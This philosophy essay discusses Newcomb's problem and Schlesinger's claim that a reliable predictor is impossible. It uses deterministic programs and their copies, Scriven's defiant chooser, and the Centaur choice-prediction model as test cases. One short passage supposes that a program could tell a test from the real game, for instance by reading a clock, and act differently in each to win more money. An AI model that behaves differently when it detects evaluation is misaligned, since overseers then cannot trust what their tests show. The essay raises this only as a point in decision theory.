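Schmidt asks instead how people in the dwarfs' world would describe their choices. Suppose tiny robots kill a dwarf whenever they predict that a player will take the £1,000. A player who knows this takes the money anyway. Schmidt thinks a court would convict the player of causing a death that happened the day before. The defence could argue that an earlier arrangement of particles caused both the killing and the choice. Schmidt replies that in a deterministic universe any two events have a common cause in some earlier state of the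 world, so this argument would rule out ordinary causation as well. A two-boxer could still agree that the player deserves blame but deny that the choice caused the death.

Determinism creates a problem for two-boxers too. If the past and the laws of nature fix what someone does, any situation in which that person acts differently has a different past or different laws. Arif Ahmed used predetermined choices to challenge causal decision theory. Sandgren and Williamson responded with a "selective" version of the theory, but Toby Solomon, in *Causal Decision Theory, Two-Boxing, and Deliberation-Compatibilism*, doubts that it still recommends two-boxing in every Newcomb problem.

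The story can be far-fetched and still serve as a counterexample to Schlesinger, provided that it is consistent. Schmidt admits that his proof that it is possible is unfinished. He has shown that sufficiently accurate local measurements would allow prediction in a world of Newtonian particles, under physically reasonable conditions. He still has to show that there could be dwarfs who calculate fast enough and can move matter enough to deliver letters without making their own forecasts wrong.

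These gaps in the physics matter little to the dispute with Schlesinger. The dwarfs can make forecasts and write cheques, people can choose, and banks can pay out without any contradiction. A contradiction arises only if we add that one-boxing is rational and that the well-wisher's advice serves the player's best interests. The natural conclusion is that one of these two claims about what the player should do is false, and the events are still possible.

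### What each answer gives up

The answers differ on whether to give up the predictor, the chooser's freedom or neither. That decision does not settle how many boxes to take:

| | Gives up | Recommends |
|---|---|---|
| Schlesinger | The predictor | Both boxes |
| Bar-Hillel and Margalit | Freedom | One box |
| Locke | Freedom, if the predictor is infallible | Both boxes |
| Craig | Neither | One box |
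| Lewis | Neither | Both boxes |

Ahern declined to choose, finding it equally implausible that people control God's past beliefs without backward causation and that a free act stops being free because someone foresaw it. Craig replied that Ahern had derived a contradiction from divine foreknowledge and should therefore reject such foreknowledge, as Schlesinger did.

Those who give up freedom must explain why the predictor threatens it when everyday forecasts do not. One possible explanation is that people rarely try to defeat everyday forecasts. Suppose a forecaster could say each night which shoe a man would put on first, and the man lost money whenever the forecast was right. If he kept losing, we might doubt that he was in control. But one-boxers do not want to defeat the predictor, because they get $1,000,000 when it is right about them. Its success with them is therefore weak evidence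 that they could not have done otherwise. The explanation fits two-boxers better, since each of them would gain $1,000,000 if the predictor were wrong.

To keep both freedom and the predictor, Craig has to say that the chooser can take both boxes, and that if they did, God would have believed something different yesterday. Each claim is plausible by itself, but together they imply that people have a kind of power over the past. Craig accepts this power on the grounds that it is not causal.

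Some philosophers reject the problem as posed. Isaac Levi thought Nozick's description left out probabilities that the chooser needs. Maitzen and Wilson, in *Newcomb's Hidden Regress*, argue that the game's circumstances generate a regress that makes the problem ill-formed. Like Schlesinger, they conclude that the story cannot be told as Nozick told it, but they blame the set-up of the game, whereas Schlesinger blamed the predictor's skill.

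## Whether the argument applies to artificial agents

Two months before his reply to Cargile and to Benditt and Ross, Schlesinger published a paper contrasting people with machines, listed by the APJ as "An Important Necessary Difference Between People and Mindless Machines" (*American Philosophical Quarterly*, July 1976, pages 205 to 212). The title doesn't identify the difference, but the order of chapters in his book *Religion and Scientific Method* (1977) suggests he thought that machines are predictable in a way people are not. His chapters on Newcomb's problem are in a part called "Free Will, Men and Machines". Chapters on the "absolute incompetence" of predictors and on the predictor as a diagnostician follow the reductio, and two chapters on kinds of machine come after those. A list of chapters cannot confirm this reading.

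The word "necessary" suggests that better engineering could not remove the difference. The word "mindless" leaves open whether a machine with a mind would count as a person for this purpose.

If the difference between people and machines is predictability, there must be a reason the well-wisher argument doesn't apply to machines, since none of its steps depends on what the chooser is made of.

### A program and its copy

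Lewis (1979), in *Prisoners' Dilemma Is a Newcomb Problem*, suggests predicting a choice by simulation: make a replica of the chooser, put it in a replica of the situation and see what it does. The replica could be a duplicate made atom by atom, but it could also be a pattern of bits in a computer or beads on an abacus. Human replicas are hard to come by, whereas anyone can copy a program. Suppose the game goes like this:

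1. A programmer writes a deterministic program, which always gives the same output for the same input. The input describes Newcomb's problem, and the output is either "one box" or "both boxes".
2. The predictor runs a copy of the program on that input.
3. The predictor puts $1,000,000 in the closed box if the copy's output is "one box", and otherwise leaves it empty.
4. The original program runs on the same input, and the programmer receives the contents of whatever it takes.

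The prediction is always right unless the hardware fails, so a one-boxing program earns $1,000,000 and a two-boxing program earns $1,000. Unlike Schmidt's dwarfs, this predictor does not require a universe that obeys classical physics.

A well-wisher could look into the closed box just before the original program runs. Whatever the box contains, the programmer would get $1,000 more if the program output "both boxes", so the well-wisher prefers that output. If one-boxing is right, Schlesinger's contradiction follows as before. But people could actually play this game, so it cannot be impossible. Either the well-wisher argument is unsound or the program does not choose freely in Schlesinger's sense.

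Schlesinger might object that running a copy only diagnoses the program's present state and does not predict anything. The contradiction would remain, because the money depends on the copy's output whatever we call the procedure. Lewis points out that nobody in Newcomb's problem has to make a prediction. A computer could send a pulse of current to a machine that puts the money in the box, without anyone forming a belief about the choice.

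### Does the program choose freely?

One reason to exempt the program is that a mindless thing has no interests, so nobody can want what is best for it. In this example the programmer gets the money, so the well-wisher can want what is best for the programmer instead. The payoffs are the same as before.

Schlesinger could then say that the programmer chooses when writing the code. That choice comes before the copy runs and affects what goes into the box, so even a committed two-boxer should write a one-boxing program. On this view, the program merely carries out a decision, and the predictor has not predicted a free choice. The reply is less convincing if the program works out its answer by a long calculation whose result the programmer does not know. The programmer has then chosen a method, and it is still an open question which output would be best once the box is full or empty.

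A better reason for the exemption is that the program could not have given any other output, so advising it to take both boxes is pointless. But the same would be true of a person whose brain and surroundings determined their choice. To exempt the program while keeping the argument for people, Schlesinger would need an extra premise that earlier events do not determine people's free choices, which the well-wisher argument does not establish.

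Even that premise would not rule out a modestly successful predictor, because an undetermined choice can still be more likely to go one way than the other. Lewis notes that a poor replica is enough to create Newcomb's problem, and that the most readily available replica of a person is another person in the same position. In his version of the prisoner's dilemma, two people separately decide whether to take $1,000, and each gets $1,000,000 only if the other declines. If they tend to think alike, each person's choice is evidence about the other's. They face Newcomb's problem if each thinks the other's choice matches their own more than 50.05% of the time, which is the same threshold.

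A well-wisher who knew what one of them had done would advise the other to take the $1,000. If Schlesinger's contradiction shows that the predictor is impossible, it should also show that two people cannot think alike even to this small degree. That conclusion is hard to believe, and denying that programs are free does not avoid it.

### Where the well-wisher argument fails

The argument may instead be unsound. Lewis would reject the assumption that one-boxing is right, even for two choosers who are certain to decide alike, and Craig would reject the well-wisher's advice. Rejecting either one removes the contradiction.

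The program makes their disagreement more concrete. There are two ways in which a program that takes one box might have taken both:

- A stray electrical fault could have changed the original's output after the copy had run. The million would still have been in the box, and the programmer would have received $1,001,000.
- The programmer could have written different code. The copy would then have contained the different code too, and the programmer would have received $1,000.

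Lewis usually imagines a different choice while holding the past fixed, which is like imagining the fault, whereas Craig lets the past vary, which is like imagining the different code. Both descriptions of what would have happened are true, so a well-wisher who sees the million can hope for a fault and also be glad that the programmer wrote a one-boxing program. These attitudes don't conflict, because the fault would change only one output, while the code also produced the copy's output. Schlesinger's phrase "best interests" covers both attitudes.

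This explains how a reliable predictor and a sincere well-wisher can coexist, though it does not settle which choice is rational. A flaw in the argument therefore explains the example better than the program's lack of freedom does.

### Randomness and different inputs

A program might use random numbers. If they come from an ordinary random-number generator, which calculates them from a starting value called a seed, the predictor can give the copy the same seed and the outputs will still match. The same method works for a language model that picks its words at random, provided that the hardware reproduces the calculation exactly.

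A quantum source is different because the copy's random draws would be independent of the original's. Suppose everyone knows that a program takes one box with probability 0.9. The copy's output then gives no further information about the original's. The closed box is 90% likely to be full whichever choice the original makes, so two-boxing is worth $1,000 more on either way of calculating.

The conflict returns if the chooser is unsure which kind of program it is. Suppose half of all programs take one box with probability 0.9 and the other half do so with probability 0.1. Given either output from the original, the chance that the copy's output matches is

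(0.9 × 0.9) + (0.1 × 0.1) = 0.82

One-boxing is then worth $820,000 by the expected-utility argument, and two-boxing $181,000. Undetermined choices can therefore still produce a Newcomb problem. Nozick's rule against randomising would exclude these programs from his version of the game.

The forecast can be even less reliable if the program receives different inputs in the test and in the real game. A program that could distinguish the two, perhaps by reading a clock, could take one box in the test and both in the game, and earn $1,001,000. To prevent this, the predictor has to make the two situations look identical to the program.

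Telling the program what is in the closed box also changes its input. The predictor can no longer just run the copy once, because it has to decide what to tell the copy. There are four possible programs:

| What the program does | Contents that make the prediction right |
|---|---|
| Takes one box whatever it sees | $1,000,000 |
| Takes both boxes whatever it sees | Nothing |
| Takes one box if the closed box is full, both if it is empty | Either |
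| Takes both boxes if the closed box is full, one if it is empty | Neither |

No predictor can succeed against the program in the bottom row, although it is deterministic and very simple, because it reads the forecast and does the opposite. In Schlesinger's argument, the well-wisher never has to speak, so the chooser never learns the forecast.

### A chooser determined to defy prediction

Scriven (1965), in *An Essential Unpredictability in Human Behavior*, argued that such a chooser can be unpredictable even if the predictor keeps the forecast secret. His argument has three conditions:

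1. The chooser is rational and is able to take any of the available options.
2. The chooser wants to falsify any prediction about the choice more than they want any particular option.
3. The chooser knows all the information that the predictor uses and has the time and the means to work out what follows from it.

If the information implies that the chooser will take a certain option, the chooser can work this out too and will then take a different one, so the prediction is false. Scriven concludes that the information either contains an error or implies no prediction. The chooser could also pick at random, but with *n* options a guess about the choice would still be right one time in *n*. The chooser avoids that risk by working out the prediction and acting against it.

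Scriven applied the argument to computers as well, and thought that the desire to defy prediction would be "a simple matter to program". He did not conclude that determinism is false. A defiant choice can have causes that we could identify afterwards, even if nobody could have used them to predict it. Takács goes further in *One Approach to the Necessary Conditions of Free Will*, using a paradox of predictability to argue against scientific determinism.

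In *Scriven on Human Unpredictability* (1966), Lewis and Richardson replied that Scriven had relied on a hidden premise. To show that a choice is unpredictable in principle, he needs a predictor with enough time and computing power to finish its calculation, and a chooser with enough of both to duplicate it. But the amount each needs depends on how much calculating the other does, and there may be no pair of amounts that lets both finish.

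Suppose, for example, that the predictor and the chooser each have to simulate the other's entire calculation and then add at least one step. Each then needs more steps than the other, so they cannot both finish. If the predictor finishes, its prediction is right. If it does not, it has to guess, and we learn only that it needed a faster computer or more time.

Lewis and Richardson accept that for any given predictor there could be a chooser it cannot predict, but Scriven wanted the stronger conclusion that some chooser could defeat every possible predictor. Giving the chooser unlimited time does not establish this, because if the predictor has unlimited time too, either both finish, as the hidden premise requires, or both calculate forever. Lewis and Richardson therefore read Scriven's proof as a reductio of his premise, and Schlesinger's critics can read Schlesinger's argument the same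 way.

Even if Scriven were right, his argument would not help Schlesinger, because someone playing Newcomb's game for money has no general motive to defy the predictor. Scriven's second condition, in its general form, requires the worst payoff from surprising the predictor to be better than the best payoff from doing what it expected. Newcomb's problem does not meet this condition. The worst payoff from surprising the predictor is nothing, for taking one box when it expected two, and the best payoff from doing what it expected is $1,000,000, for taking one box.

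Working out the forecast would not create the motive to defy it either. Defying a forecast of one-boxing would gain the chooser $1,000, but defying a forecast of two-boxing would lose $1,000. Someone who only wanted money would take both boxes in either case, and a predictor could easily foresee that.

Scriven also describes a mysterious predicting device that works perfectly during a trial period and fails afterwards. Once the trial has shown the device to be reliable, its readings become part of the information the predictor uses. A defiant chooser who has the same information can then falsify them. Schlesinger needed a reason to distrust a perfect track record, and this gives him one, but only for choosers who want to defy the predictor and can find out its forecast.

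### Predicting real choices

Researchers can now predict many human choices without copying the people who make them. In *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition*, Binz and colleagues (2025) built a model called Centaur by training an existing language model on more than 10 million choices by over 60,000 people in 160 psychology experiments. Centaur was better than existing cognitive models at predicting the behaviour of participants who were not in its training data, and it also generalised to altered versions of the tasks.

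These are deliberate choices, but their payoffs do not depend on Centaur's forecasts, so the results do not directly test Schlesinger's claim. A direct test would use the model's forecast to decide whether to fill the closed box before each person chose. The experimenters would have to check the model's accuracy separately for one-boxers and two-boxers, because if most people chose the same way, it could have a good overall record by making the same forecast every time.

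The model's accuracy would not have to be high. If both groups were the same size and the model predicted 60% of each correctly, its record would be two standard errors above chance after 100 games. At 51% accuracy, this would take about 10,000 games. Even with the errors, either result would be good evidence of a predictor that the reductio rules out.

Such an experiment could not show that the players were free in the sense that nothing determined their choices, or that either choice was rational. Someone convinced by the reductio could also attribute any finite run of successes to luck. The copied program's forecasts are harder to attribute to luck, because anyone who reads the code can see why they are right.
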